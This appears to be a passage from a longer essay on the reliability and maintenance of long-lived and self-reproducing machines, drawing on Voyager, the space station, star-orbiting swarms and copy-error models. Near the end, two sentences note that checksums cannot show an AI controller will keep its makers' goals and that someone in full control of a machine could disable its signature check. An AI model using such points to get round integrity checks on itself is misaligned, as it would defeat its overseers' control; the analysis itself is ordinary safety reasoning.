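Two units last 1.5 times as long as one, ten last 2.9 times as long, and a thousand last 7.5 times as long. If robots last five years on average, half of a group of a thousand would fail in the first three and a half years, but the last would run for about 37 years.

Wear reduces the gain further because the units age together. Under the wear-out law in the previous section (β = 3), ten units last only 1.6 times as long as one. Redundancy helps far more in short jobs. A single unit with a mean life of five years has an 18 percent chance of failing within a year, but the chance that three such units all fail within a year is 0.6 percent.

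Designers can do better by keeping the spares switched off. If spares do not age in storage, ten units last ten times as long as one, since each starts its life when the one before it fails. But something has to notice each failure and switch to the next unit. If the switch works with probability p each time, the mean life is

(1/λ)(1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p) times the life of one unit. With a switch that works 90 percent of the time, ten units last 6.5 times as long as one, and no number of spares can bring the figure above ten.

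Shared causes of failure also limit how long a system lasts. A power surge, a software bug or a flaw in the common design can disable every unit at once. If units last five years on average and shared causes account for 5 percent of their failures, an event that disables all the units occurs once a century on average. The system's mean life therefore cannot exceed 100 years, however many spares it has.

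### What repair adds

Repair greatly changes how long a system lasts. If two units each have a mean life of five years and either can do the job alone, the pair lasts 7.5 years on average without repair, with 2.5 years until the first failure and five more until the second.

Now suppose someone replaces each failed unit within a day on average. A unit still fails every 2.5 years, but the system stops only if the other unit fails during the repair. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,826, the number of days in five years. The pair therefore gets through roughly 1,826 failures, 2.5 years apart, and lasts about 4,600 years.

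The exact calculation uses two waiting times. Let μ be the repair rate (365 a year if a repair takes a day), T₂ the mean time until the system stops when both units are working, and T₁ the mean time when only one is. Then

T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁,

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + T₂ × μ/(λ + μ).

The second equation says that with one unit working, the next event comes after 1/(λ + μ) on average, and that with probability μ/(λ + μ) it is a repair, which puts the system back where it started. Solving the two equations gives

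T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²).

With λ = 0.2 a year, the results are as follows.

| Average time to replace a failed unit | Mean life of the pair (years) |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 7.5 |
| One year | 20 |
| One month | 158 |
| One week | 660 |
| One day | 4,570 |

No real pair of machines would last 4,570 years. The calculation assumes that the units fail independently. If 5 percent of failures had a shared cause, the mean life would drop to just under 100 years. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure at once. If people checked the units only once a year, a dead one could go unnoticed for months, and the pair would last about 30 years. If one failure in a hundred brought down the whole system through a faulty switchover, the pair would last about 240 years. The calculation also leaves out wear and assumes that every replacement works.

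Another assumption is an endless supply of new units. The pair would use about 1,800 of them in 4,570 years. With ten spares and no further deliveries, it would install the last one after about 25 years and stop working after 32.5. A self-reproducing factory can avoid this limit for any unit it makes itself, but not for the chips it imports.

### Errors that leave the hardware sound

One way to correct transient errors, such as flipped bits, is to have three computers do the same calculation and let a circuit called a voter pass on the majority's answer. If each computer is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

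3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

An error rate of 1 percent becomes 0.03 percent.

This assumes a perfect voter. Von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which began as lectures in 1952, asked whether a computer could be reliable if every part of it, including the voters, sometimes made mistakes. If a voter errs with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

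ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A voter that errs once in a thousand times would thus turn the 1 percent into 0.13 percent, mostly through its own mistakes.

A long calculation needs many rounds of voting, and the formula gives the error rate when the output of each round becomes the input of the next. If voters err 1 percent of the time, the error rate settles just above 1 percent. If they err 10 percent of the time, it settles near 15 percent. If they err at least one time in six, each round adds at least as many errors as it removes, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. Computing is harder than preserving a single bit, because each step combines several inputs that may all be wrong. Von Neumann found that a simple scheme using three copies of whole circuits works only if the parts err no more than about 0.7 percent of the time.

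He also designed a scheme that needs fewer parts for long calculations. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal, and counts the bundle as a 1 if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a 1. After each step, the machine corrects errors in the bundle by taking majority votes among wires picked at random. If 7 percent of the wires are wrong and the voting components fail once in 200 times, about 1.9 percent of the wires are wrong afterward.

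The chance that too many wires go wrong together falls exponentially as bundles get larger. Von Neumann calculated the bundle size needed for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors. If each part erred once in 200 operations, every wire would have to be replaced by a bundle of about 14,000, far too many to build. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the error to zero. This holds if people read the answer from a whole bundle, since a single output wire is wrong at least as often as the part that drives it.

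Modern parts err far less often than once in 200 times, so three copies are usually enough. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analyzed triple redundancy for real computers with imperfect voters. Designers can triplicate the voters as well, so that one faulty voter affects only one of the three copies.

Stored information also decays and so needs active maintenance, as Gács (1986) points out. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a bit, and each has a 1 percent chance of flipping in any year. If the machine compares the copies every year and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, the chance that it has lost the bit after a century is about 3 percent. If it compares them only once, at the end of the century, the chance is about 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

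### Why voting does not cure permanent damage

In von Neumann's model, parts make mistakes at random, so a part that has just been wrong will probably be right next time, whereas a burned-out part stays wrong. If one of three computers that vote on each answer is always wrong, an error in either of the other two produces a wrong majority. If those two each have a 1 percent error rate, the result is wrong about 2 percent of the time, twice as often as with a single working computer.

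The triple also lasts less time on average than a single computer, because it needs two of its three units working. If each unit fails at a rate λ, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average and the second after another 1/(2λ), for a total of 5/6 of the mean life of one unit. A triple built from computers with a mean life of five years would last about 4.2 years on average. Triple redundancy is still worthwhile on short missions. After six months, the chance that the triple has failed is 2.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for one computer.

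Larger bundles only postpone the problem. If parts last five years on average and nobody replaces them, a third are dead after two years. A dead part whose output is stuck at 0 or 1 is wrong about half the time, so one output in six is wrong by then. Voting stops working at that error rate. Switching off dead parts so that they no longer vote helps for a while, but the system still eventually needs new parts.

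### Voyager's shrinking stock of backups

NASA launched the identical spacecraft Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977, and both were still in contact with Earth in late 2026. They are the best test so far of how long redundancy can keep machines working without new parts. Each has three computers with backups, as well as spare thrusters, radios and sensors. Engineers can switch between units or change the software by radio, but they cannot replace any hardware.

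*Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) lists the backups that the spacecraft had used or lost in nearly 40 years. The table shows some of them.

| Equipment | What happened | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters that keep both spacecraft pointed | Failed or degraded | All on backup units |
| Voyager 2's radio receivers | One lost, a capacitor in the other failed in 1978 | No spare; engineers must work out which frequency will get through |
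| Voyager 1's frequency reference | Failed in 1991 | On backup |
| Voyager 1's attitude-control circuits | Engineers switched to the backup in 2002 | Backup's star tracker degrading |
| Voyager 1's transmitter amplifier | Backup badly degraded | No usable spare |

Voyager 2 also shows how switching can go wrong. A faulty decoder on the spacecraft sometimes issues extra power commands along with the intended one. In 1998, an extra command turned off part of the radio transmitter, and engineers lost contact for two and a half days. The fault occurred again in 2006 and 2011, when they were testing or switching backup units. They have since changed one of the spacecraft's automatic fault responses so that it issues dummy commands instead of power commands that could do harm.

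The spacecraft have recovered well from transient faults. In 1989, Voyager 2 switched to a backup telemetry line, possibly after a cosmic ray hit, and a simple reset fixed the problem, according to JPL's *Interruption of Voyager 2 Telemetry Signal* (1989). In 2010, a single bit flipped in the computer that formats its data. Resetting the bit repaired the computer, but science data took about four weeks to return, and engineers needed another four and a half months to resynchronize the clocks.

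The permanent fault of 2023 was harder to deal with. On November 14 of that year, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. NASA (2024) traced the problem to the same kind of computer, where about 3 percent of the memory no longer worked. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* identifies the failed part as a chip that stored only 256 bits. Each bit belonged to a different 16-bit word, so the failure ruined 256 of the memory's 8,192 words. The backup computer could not take over because its own memory had failed in 1981.

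The engineers moved the software instead. No free stretch of memory was long enough for the affected code, so they cut the code into pieces, stored the pieces wherever they fit, and updated every reference to the old locations. They had no test equipment left, and according to EEJournal they checked the new code only by reading it. They sent the first part on April 18, 2024, and learned two days later that it had worked. By June the spacecraft had resumed normal science. The fix did not repair the damaged memory, and it left less free space for future fixes.

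### Voyager's power supply and its condition in 2026

On the Voyager spacecraft, the power supply is a shared cause of failure that no backup can remove. Each spacecraft has three generators that turn heat from decaying plutonium into electricity, and all three weaken together. A spare generator would not have helped, because its plutonium would have decayed just as fast in storage.

Matsumoto reports that in 2016 Voyager 1 had 252 watts of power and needed about 200 to run with all its science instruments off. It was losing about 4 watts a year, so the surplus would have lasted until about 2029. Radioactive decay causes about half of this loss. The rest occurs because the devices that convert heat to electricity become less efficient as they age and cool.

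On April 17, 2026, engineers shut down a particle detector on Voyager 1 after an unexpected drop in power, leaving two working instruments, according to Fox News' *NASA shuts off Voyager 1 instrument to save power*. In September they switched from three devices that help keep the spacecraft warm to others that use less power, and had to switch all three at once to keep the heat properly distributed. Without the change, they would have had to shut down another instrument as early as summer 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026).

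The same article describes a new fault, in which antennas on Earth could not detect Voyager 1 on October 18 and 19. Its signal returned on October 20, before engineers had sent any commands. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the spacecraft had automatically switched to the backups, but they did not yet know why they had lost contact.

On November 14, Voyager 1's data stopped again. Antennas still received its carrier, the radio wave that normally carries the data. *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (Jspace News, 2026) explains that the transmitter must therefore be working and the spacecraft must still be pointing at Earth. NASA suspects the computer that formats the data, as in 2023 (IBTimes UK, *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*). A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another 24. On November 27, engineers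 were still looking for the cause (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). If more memory has failed, they will have less room to work around it than they had in 2024.

The Voyager spacecraft show that carefully built machines can work for almost half a century without new parts. But they are the longest-running spacecraft ever built, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical machine would last. They have also had constant help. About 12 full-time staff ran the mission in 2016, and the hardest recoveries depended on people who could diagnose faults nobody had planned for. Some recoveries were automatic. In 2014, when one of Voyager 1's processors went into an error state, software that engineers had written nearly 20 years earlier restarted its critical functions as intended.

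### Repair visits to the space station and Hubble

The International Space Station has had a crew since November 2000, and its builders designed many of its parts to be replaced. Astronauts have changed pumps, computers and other equipment. Between 2017 and 2021, they replaced the 48 original batteries of its main power system with 24 newer ones. Unlike a failed part on Voyager, a failed pump on the station can be replaced, as long as a spare is on board or a cargo ship can bring one.

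Even so, the station will not last indefinitely. Its modules and the frame that connects them expand and contract as it passes in and out of sunlight, and every docking puts a load on them. Crews can patch a leak, but they have no practical way to replace the main structure piece by piece. Even a few parts that nobody can replace therefore limit how long a repaired system lasts.

The Hubble Space Telescope has operated both with and without repairs. Astronauts visited it five times, and on the last visit, in 2009, they fitted six new gyroscopes, which the telescope uses to point itself. Nobody has repaired it since. By June 2024, only two of the six gyroscopes were still usable, and NASA began to run the telescope on one, with the other in reserve.

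### Designing a probe to last 50 years

No one can visit a probe to repair it after it leaves the solar system. In 2021, a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory completed a study for NASA of a mission called Interstellar Probe, which would travel about twice as fast as Voyager and work for at least 50 years. Like Voyager, it would run on plutonium, which gives off about a third less heat after 50 years.

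Suppose such a probe needs all 20 of its subsystems, and the designers want a 90 percent chance that it still works after 50 years. The next table gives the mean life each unit would need if failures were random and independent and any one copy could do its subsystem's work.

| Copies of each subsystem | Mean life needed per copy (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 660 |
| 3 | 260 |

The second copy helps far more than the third. But if 5 percent of failures disabled both copies of a subsystem, the chance of success for the probe with two of each would fall from 90 to 84 percent. Designers can reduce these shared failures by building the copies differently from each other, but this requires more development and testing.

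A mean life of 660 years requires only that failures are rare for 50 years and that wear does not set in before then. Nobody can wait 50 years to check this before launch, so engineers run parts hotter or harder than normal to age them faster, then work out how long they would last in ordinary use. This method works only for kinds of wear that engineers already understand.

The people who run a long mission from the ground are hard to replace. Matsumoto reports that many of Voyager's designers had died by 2016, that the mission had lost its test equipment because nobody could maintain it, and that the old programming languages made younger staff hard to recruit. A 50-year probe would outlast most careers, so its designers have to plan for later engineers who never met them.

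Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study from the 1970s, proposed a much larger probe that would take about 50 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away. By the end of the flight, a reply from Earth would take about 12 years, so the probe would have to deal with faults by itself. Its designers added mobile repair robots, called wardens, to look after the ship. Wardens that only fitted spares would eventually run out of them, like the pair with ten spares. With a workshop on board, they could make a replacement for whichever part had failed, but they would also have to maintain the workshop and themselves.

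## What maintenance costs as a system grows

A probe that carries a workshop can replace whatever breaks, but its robots cannot do other work while they make and fit the parts. In a self-reproducing factory, repairs take time that the machines could have spent building copies.

### The maintenance share

Suppose each machine fails λ times a year on average, and each repair takes w machine-years of work, including the work of making the new part. The maintenance share, the fraction of working capacity that goes into repairs, is then

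s = λw.

If each machine fails twice a year and each repair takes ten machine-days, repairs occupy 2 × 10/365, or about 5.5 percent, of the machines. A system of a thousand machines needs about 55 of them for repairs. A system of a billion has about 63 failures every second and needs about 55 million repairers, which is still 5.5 percent. A large number of failures therefore does not show that a large system cannot keep up with repairs.

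The repairers also break down. The formula accounts for this if the thousand machines include the 55 repairers, which then also repair one another. If repairers make up a share s of all machines, each productive machine needs s/(1 − s) repairers, which is 0.06 at 5.5 percent, one at 50 percent and nine at 90 percent. At 100 percent, each machine breaks down as soon as it has done enough work to repair one other, so no capacity is left for production.

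With maintenance included, the growth rate becomes

g = b(1 − s) − d,

where d now counts only the machines that are beyond repair. Idle time comes on top. If each broken machine waits ten days for its repair, the system loses another 5.5 percent of its capacity.

### When the share rises with size

The maintenance share stays constant only if the work per repair stays constant. The table shows how much a system can grow before a share of 1 percent reaches 100 percent, for several ways the work per repair might increase.

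| Work per repair grows with | Example | Expansion before the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each factory repairs itself | No limit |
| Cube root of size | Repairers travel from the center of a swarm in space | 1 million times |
| Square root of size | Repairers travel from the center of a flat site | 10,000 times |
| Size itself | Every failure stops the whole system | 100 times |

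The cube root comes from geometry. A swarm with a million times as many machines, spaced as before, is 100 times as wide, so a trip from a central depot takes 100 times as long. The calculation assumes that travel is nearly all of the work from the start. If travel were only a tenth of it, a millionfold expansion would raise the share from 1 to about 11 percent. The builders could also easily postpone the limit by adding a depot for every thousand machines, which would keep trips from getting longer. Only parts that come from a single place, such as a distant chip plant, would still have to travel farther.

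Systems that stop entirely when one part fails have a more serious problem. In the AI training clusters described earlier, one failed chip could halt all the others. Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of failures, and each failure idles twice as many chips. This is why Meta split its largest cluster into groups that can restart separately. A factory can get the same protection by keeping stocks of parts between stages, so that a broken furnace does not immediately stop the assembly robots.

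In some respects, larger systems need fewer resources per factory for maintenance. Suppose a remote factory averages one failure of a certain type of pump between deliveries. To be 99 percent sure of having enough spares, it must store four. A hundred such factories that share a store need about 124 spares instead of 400, because factories with few failures largely offset those with many. They can also share test equipment that no single factory would use often.

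### Why animals stop growing

Animals are an example of a system whose maintenance share does rise with size. In 2001, the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a model in which an animal divides its energy between maintaining its tissue and making more. If m is the animal's mass, its growth is

dm/dt = cm^(3/4) − km,

where c and k are constants. The first term is the energy supply, which the model derives from the way blood vessels branch. The second is the cost of upkeep, which is proportional to the amount of tissue. When an animal doubles in mass, its supply rises by only 68 percent while its upkeep doubles.

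Growth stops at the mass M where maintenance uses the whole energy supply. At a smaller mass m, maintenance uses a fraction (m/M)^(1/4) of the supply. An animal at a ten-thousandth of its adult mass uses 10 percent of its energy for maintenance, and one at a sixteenth uses half. Growth in grams per day is fastest at about a third of adult mass, when maintenance uses three-quarters of the supply.

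The equation fits the growth of many species well, but this is only weak evidence for the role of blood vessels, because several different assumptions about energy lead to equations of the same form. Some biologists also think that energy supply is not what stops growth, since animals can take in more energy than usual when they need to, for example in cold weather.

A factory that sent all its power and materials through one central network might run into a similar limit as it expanded. A field of separate factories, each with its own mine and solar panels, would be more like a herd of elephants, which uses no larger a share of its energy for upkeep than a single elephant does. This is a reason to copy a factory once it reaches a convenient size instead of enlarging it further.

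### How long a machine has to last

A population of machines can grow only if the average machine makes more than one copy of itself before it wears out. The number of copies a machine makes in its lifetime is its reproduction number, which is bL for a machine that builds b copies a year and lasts L years.

Growth also depends on when the machines wear out. Suppose every machine stops for good at age L. The machines that stop this year were built L years ago, when the population was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Losses are therefore be^(−gL) for each machine in the stock, and the growth rate satisfies

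g = b(1 − e^(−gL)).

The table gives the solutions for b = 1, which means the machines work together and new capacity comes into use as soon as it is ready. The last column is for machines that instead fail at random ages with the same average life, so that g = b − 1/L.

| Life L (years) | Growth rate if all wear out at age L | Growth rate if failures are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
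| 3 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If machines wear out at a fixed age, extending their life from two years to five raises the growth rate by about a quarter. Making them last forever would add less than 1 percent more, because hardly any machines in a growing population are old. Random failures slow growth more, because they also destroy young machines that would have made many copies. Fast growth therefore depends on machines rarely failing in their first few years, and a long average life by itself adds little.

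The same reasoning applies to repair. A population of machines that lasted forever but needed 5.5 percent of capacity for repairs would grow at a rate of 0.945, almost exactly as fast as one whose machines needed no repairs but were scrapped at age three.

Durability can even slow growth if it takes extra material. A sturdy machine might last 25 years and make one copy a year, while a light one that takes half as much work to build might make two copies a year (b = 2) but last only two years. The sturdy machines grow at a rate of 1.00 and the light ones at 1.96. This is why Binder designed his solar power system to last one year. He points out in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* that each generation of equipment only has to last longer than it takes to replicate.

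Once growth stops, the advantage shifts to the sturdy machines. A population of constant size must replace 1/L of its machines each year, which takes 1/(bL) of its capacity, the reciprocal of the reproduction number. The sturdy machines need 4 percent of their capacity for replacement, and the light ones need 25 percent.

Even short-lived equipment can take little energy to keep replacing if it is light enough. Binder's solar power system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it, not counting the factories, so replacing it every year would take 2.8 percent of its output. Today's panels need about 6 percent if they take 1.57 years to generate the energy used to make them and last 25 years. But a heavier version of Binder's system that took twice the energy to make and lasted ten years would need only 0.6 percent, and a fifth as much material would be recycled each year.

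The builders could use light machines for most of the expansion and switch to durable ones near the end, provided they knew roughly where growth would stop. This would work because in a population that keeps doubling, half of the final stock dates from the last doubling and seven-eighths from the last three.

### Wear and obsolescence in national accounts

Governments estimate how much of a country's capital each year's production uses up. In the United States, this depreciation, which includes that of housing and software, equals about a sixth of economic output. In the government tables that Binder used, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Power companies own mostly long-lived structures, so their capital loses about 3 percent of its value a year, while that of electronics manufacturers loses more than 15 percent.

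These rates measure lost value, so they are poor estimates of how fast machines wear out. A ten-year-old computer may work perfectly but be worth almost nothing because new ones are much better. Binder notes that such obsolescence accounts for a large share of measured depreciation. Machines that kept copying an unchanged design would not lose value this way, so their d would be lower than the rates in the tables.

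In other respects, depreciation understates the burden. National accounts treat routine repairs as a running cost of production, like electricity, and leave them out of depreciation. The tables also assume that a machine loses the same value each year however hard it works. That is reasonable for a pipeline, which mostly corrodes, but not for a lathe running day and night. Binder estimated that if all wear rose in proportion to output and labor were free, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 from 0.85 on the emergency schedule, and by about 0.09 from 1.38 if the machines never stopped. The effect is small even under this pessimistic assumption because production in his economy is much faster than wear.

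The dispute over how long AI chips last is mostly about obsolescence. Some investors worry that the largest cloud companies write off their chips too slowly and so overstate their profits. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips*, reports an analyst's view that older chips still do useful work and do not lose value that fast. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* focuses more on competition than on wear, and argues that the accounting makes costs look artificially low for roughly three to six years. Neither argument is evidence of when the chips would physically fail. A company short of electricity may scrap a working chip because a new one does more with the same power, but a remote factory that cannot make better chips would run the old one until it broke.

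### Keeping crews supplied in space

The International Space Station is a better guide to how much work it takes to keep complicated equipment running, because its crew cannot just buy a newer model. In the early 2000s, when three people lived there, NASA estimated that operating and maintaining the station took two and a half people's time, which left about 20 hours a week for research. Most of the work depended on the size of the station, not the crew. If the workload stayed the same when the crew grew to six in 2009, its share of crew time fell from 83 to 42 percent.

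Spare parts are a further burden. According to NASA presentations from the 2010s, the International Space Station held about 13 tonnes of them and another 18 tonnes were ready on the ground, together equal to about 7 percent of the station's mass. The engineers expected never to use about 95 percent of these spares, but they could not tell in advance which ones they would need. A factory that could make any part on demand could store metal and plastic instead of most of these spares.

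Mars One, a private venture that later went bankrupt, planned to send four settlers to Mars every 26 months and never bring them back. In *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission Plan* (2014), Do, Ho and colleagues at MIT calculated that under this plan, spare parts would make up 62 percent of the mass brought from Earth after 130 months. They estimated that even the first crew would need about 15 launches of a heavy rocket.

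Spares can come to make up most of the mass delivered to a growing Mars settlement. Suppose each delivery brings one new habitat, and every habitat, including the new one, needs spares equal to a third of its own mass before the next delivery. Spares then make up a quarter of the first delivery's mass and five-eighths of the fifth's. Their share rises because each delivery adds only one habitat but must carry spares for all of them, even though the maintenance needed per habitat stays the same.

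The MIT figure depends on the assumption that the settlers' equipment would be about as reliable as the space station's and that all spares would come from Earth. A workshop on Mars could make some of the heavier parts but would help less with electronics and precision valves, which are also the hardest parts for a self-reproducing factory to make.

### Collisions in a swarm around a star

A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would need maintenance even if none of its parts wore out, because collectors that drift off course can hit one another. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long such a swarm would survive if its builders abandoned it. If the orbits are tilted at random, a collector collides with another after an average time of about

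t = (P/2πF)(r/R).

P is the time a collector takes to orbit the star, R is its distance from the star, r is the thickness of the swarm, and F is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of a sphere of radius R. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, with F = 1 and r = R, the time is 58 days. At Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg would build theirs, it is two weeks. If a swarm covered only 1 percent of the sphere at the Earth's distance, the time would be about 16 years.

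Each collision also throws out fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors. In Lacki's simulations, the resulting cascade grinds down the complete swarm in a little over two days. A very sparse swarm of 340 Earth-sized plates would last about 41,000 years, although a single plate would go a million years between collisions if there were no fragments. These times are rough because the simulations treat a swarm as one evenly mixed region, but they are still very short compared with the life of a star.

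Lacki suggests arranging the collectors in a series of circular belts instead of tilting their orbits at random. Each belt would be at its own distance from the star and tilted slightly more than the one before. The belts do not cross, and collectors in neighboring belts move in nearly the same direction, so any collisions are slower at first. Halving the collision speed makes the cascade last about six times as long. But a dense swarm might need many millions of belts, spaced so closely that deviating from a circle by only one part in a million would make their orbits overlap.

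Several forces would disturb the belts. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's gravity can stretch a circular orbit tilted by more than 39 degrees into a long ellipse and back over about 150,000 years, and the stretched orbit crosses many others. A swarm of habitats with a tonne of material per square meter would have 47 times the Earth's mass, and its own gravity would disrupt it in about 7,000 years. Sunlight also pushes unevenly on collectors that differ in shape or temperature.

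*Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) describes a proposal by McInnes in which very light collectors float above the Sun's poles instead of orbiting, held up by the pressure of sunlight. They would have to keep their angle and reflectivity almost exactly right. The Sun also brightens as it ages, and Lacki's earlier paper estimates that, without adjustment, collectors hovering motionless on sunlight would drift out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

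Collectors with working controls could correct their orbits by reflecting sunlight, whereas rockets would eventually run out of propellant. Lacki calculates that a collector with a tonne of material per square meter at the Earth's distance from the Sun can change its speed by up to 0.14 kilometers a second in a thousand years. Making an orbit circular again after its eccentricity has reached 0.01 takes a change of about 0.3 kilometers a second. Since Jupiter would take tens of thousands of years to seriously disrupt the orbits, sunlight should be enough if the corrections start early, before the orbits become long ellipses. The half-millimeter layer that Armstrong proposed is far lighter per square meter and closer to the Sun, so it could change its speed by up to 0.24 kilometers a second every year.

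Thrust is therefore easier to supply than repairs to the controls. Suppose a swarm has a trillion collectors and 1 percent of them lose their steering each year. That is 27 million failures a day, but at ten machine-days per repair the maintenance share is only 0.03 percent. However, each repair must be made before the collector hits something. In a well-spaced belt, a dead collector might coast safely for thousands of years. If the builders have packed the swarm so tightly that orbits cross and collectors have to pass through gaps in one another's paths, it might collide within a single orbit. A repair robot crossing the swarm at 10 kilometers a second would take almost a year to arrive, so the builders would need to station robots throughout it.

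Lacki imagines such robots reproducing themselves, gathering the wreckage of each collision and making new collectors from it. They could not recover everything, because sunlight blows the finest dust out of the system, so they would occasionally have to mine asteroids or other solid bodies to replace the lost material.

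## Errors that build up from copy to copy

If robots maintained a swarm by building their own replacements, as Lacki imagines, the working robots would eventually be many generations removed from the first ones. If each copy were slightly worse than its parent, the line would fail in the end, however much energy and material it had.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine copies its description in one step and builds a new machine from it in another, and errors can occur in either step. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) treats the steps as the work of two machines, a copier and a builder. If the copier makes a mistake, the description changes and all later generations inherit the change. A mistake by the builder leaves the description intact but makes the new machine faulty, for example by giving it a lathe with a bent spindle. The bent spindle affects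 later generations only if the lathe makes parts for the next lathe.

### Eigen's limit on faulty instructions

In 1971 Manfred Eigen modelled molecules that copy themselves imperfectly, as part of his work on the origin of life. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, review the mathematics. Suppose a molecule is a string of n symbols, and each symbol has a probability u of changing when the molecule copies itself. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Suppose also that the original copies itself σ times as fast as any altered version. If we ignore the rare errors that happen to restore the original, it can hold its place in the population only if

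σ(1 − u)ⁿ > 1,

which for small u means roughly

n < ln σ / u.

When the copying error rate exceeds the error threshold, altered versions replace the original and the population drifts toward random strings. If the original is 100 symbols long and copies itself 10 times as fast as the altered versions (σ = 10), the threshold is about 2.3 percent per symbol.

Bratus and colleagues stress that the formula holds only if all altered versions are equally bad. If they are not, there may be no sharp threshold. In a small population, chance can also eliminate the original even when the error rate is below the threshold, although *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) notes that this takes far longer.

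The limit would be severe for a factory that copied its instructions without checking them. The NASA team's lunar factory has a memory of 272 billion bits. If every bit mattered and σ were 10, the error rate could be no higher than one in about 118 billion bits. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give one error in a million bits as typical of spacecraft communications and one in a billion as routinely achievable. Even at the better rate, each copy would contain about 272 errors.

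### How digital copying escapes the limit

A computer can detect almost all of these errors with a checksum, a short number that it calculates from the data. After copying the data, it calculates the checksum of the copy, and if the two checksums differ, it copies the data again. A 128-bit checksum has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a random error goes undetected about once in 3 × 10³⁸ corrupted copies.

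The factory would have to copy its memory in blocks and check each block against a checksum, because a copy of the whole memory would almost always contain an error. With blocks of a million bits and an error rate of one bit in a billion, about 272 of the 272,000 blocks would fail the check. Copying those again would add about 0.1 percent to the copying, and the checksums would take up about 0.01 percent more memory.

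Ellery (2022) calculates in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that 424 billion probes could fill the galaxy. If each had a memory of this size, the chance that the checksums missed even one random error while the probes multiplied would be about 3 in 10²⁵. Eigen's threshold still applies, but u is now the error rate after checking, which designers can make as small as they like.

Error-correcting codes can repair damage without rechecking the original. One Reed–Solomon code, which spacecraft use to send data to Earth, adds 32 symbols to every 223 and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the resulting 255. Ellery and Eiben point out that designers can nest such codes inside one another to reach any error rate, though this takes more memory.

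*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a paradox that Eigen noticed about early life. Without error correction, a molecule had to be short, and a short molecule could not hold the instructions for error correction. Self-reproducing machines avoid the paradox because their designers can install error correction before the first machine copies itself.

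### What a checksum misses

A checksum is only as reliable as the equipment that compares it. If a faulty checker approved one bad block in a billion, an error would get through about once in 3.7 million copies of the factory's memory. That is rare, but far more frequent than errors the checksum itself would miss. Several independent checkers could vote on each block, as computers do to mask transient faults.

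Checksums also can't detect errors made before they are computed. If a defective chip miscalculates a dimension before the computer works out the checksum, the checksum will match the wrong dimension from then on. Nor can checksums detect design flaws, which digital copying preserves perfectly. Matching checksums could show that an AI controller's program had not changed, but not that it would pursue its makers' goals in new surroundings.

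Deliberate changes are harder to catch than random ones, because someone who alters the instructions can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature is better protection. The makers sign the instructions with a secret key, and the machines carry only a second key that can verify the signature. But anyone with full control of a machine could replace that key or switch off the check.

### Kowald's failing probes

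Error-correcting codes cannot repair physical defects such as a bent spindle. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, argues that imprecise machines build less precise machines until they can no longer reproduce, even if their software never changes. Kowald, who works on ageing, offers this as a reason why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system.

The idea that errors build up from copy to copy comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are themselves partly made of proteins, so ribosomes that make mistakes build faulty ribosomes. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if ribosomes fall below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable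 level.

For probes, Kowald uses what he calls a toy model. Each generation keeps a fraction p of its parent's ability to function, so after G generations the remaining ability is

S = pᴳ.

The time that a probe needs to build a copy is

T = c/(S − S_d),

where S_d is the level at which copying stops altogether and c sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes a 5 percent loss per generation (p = 0.95), a breakdown level of 10 percent (S_d = 0.1), and a first copying time of 500 years. Each probe then flies five light-years at 1 percent of the speed of light, which takes another 500 years.

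The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. After about 45 generations they reach the breakdown level, so they never get beyond 225 light-years. Without the decline, they would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

The 5 percent loss is an illustration, not an estimate, and the range depends heavily on it:

| Loss per generation | Generations before breakdown | Range (light-years) |
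|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 |
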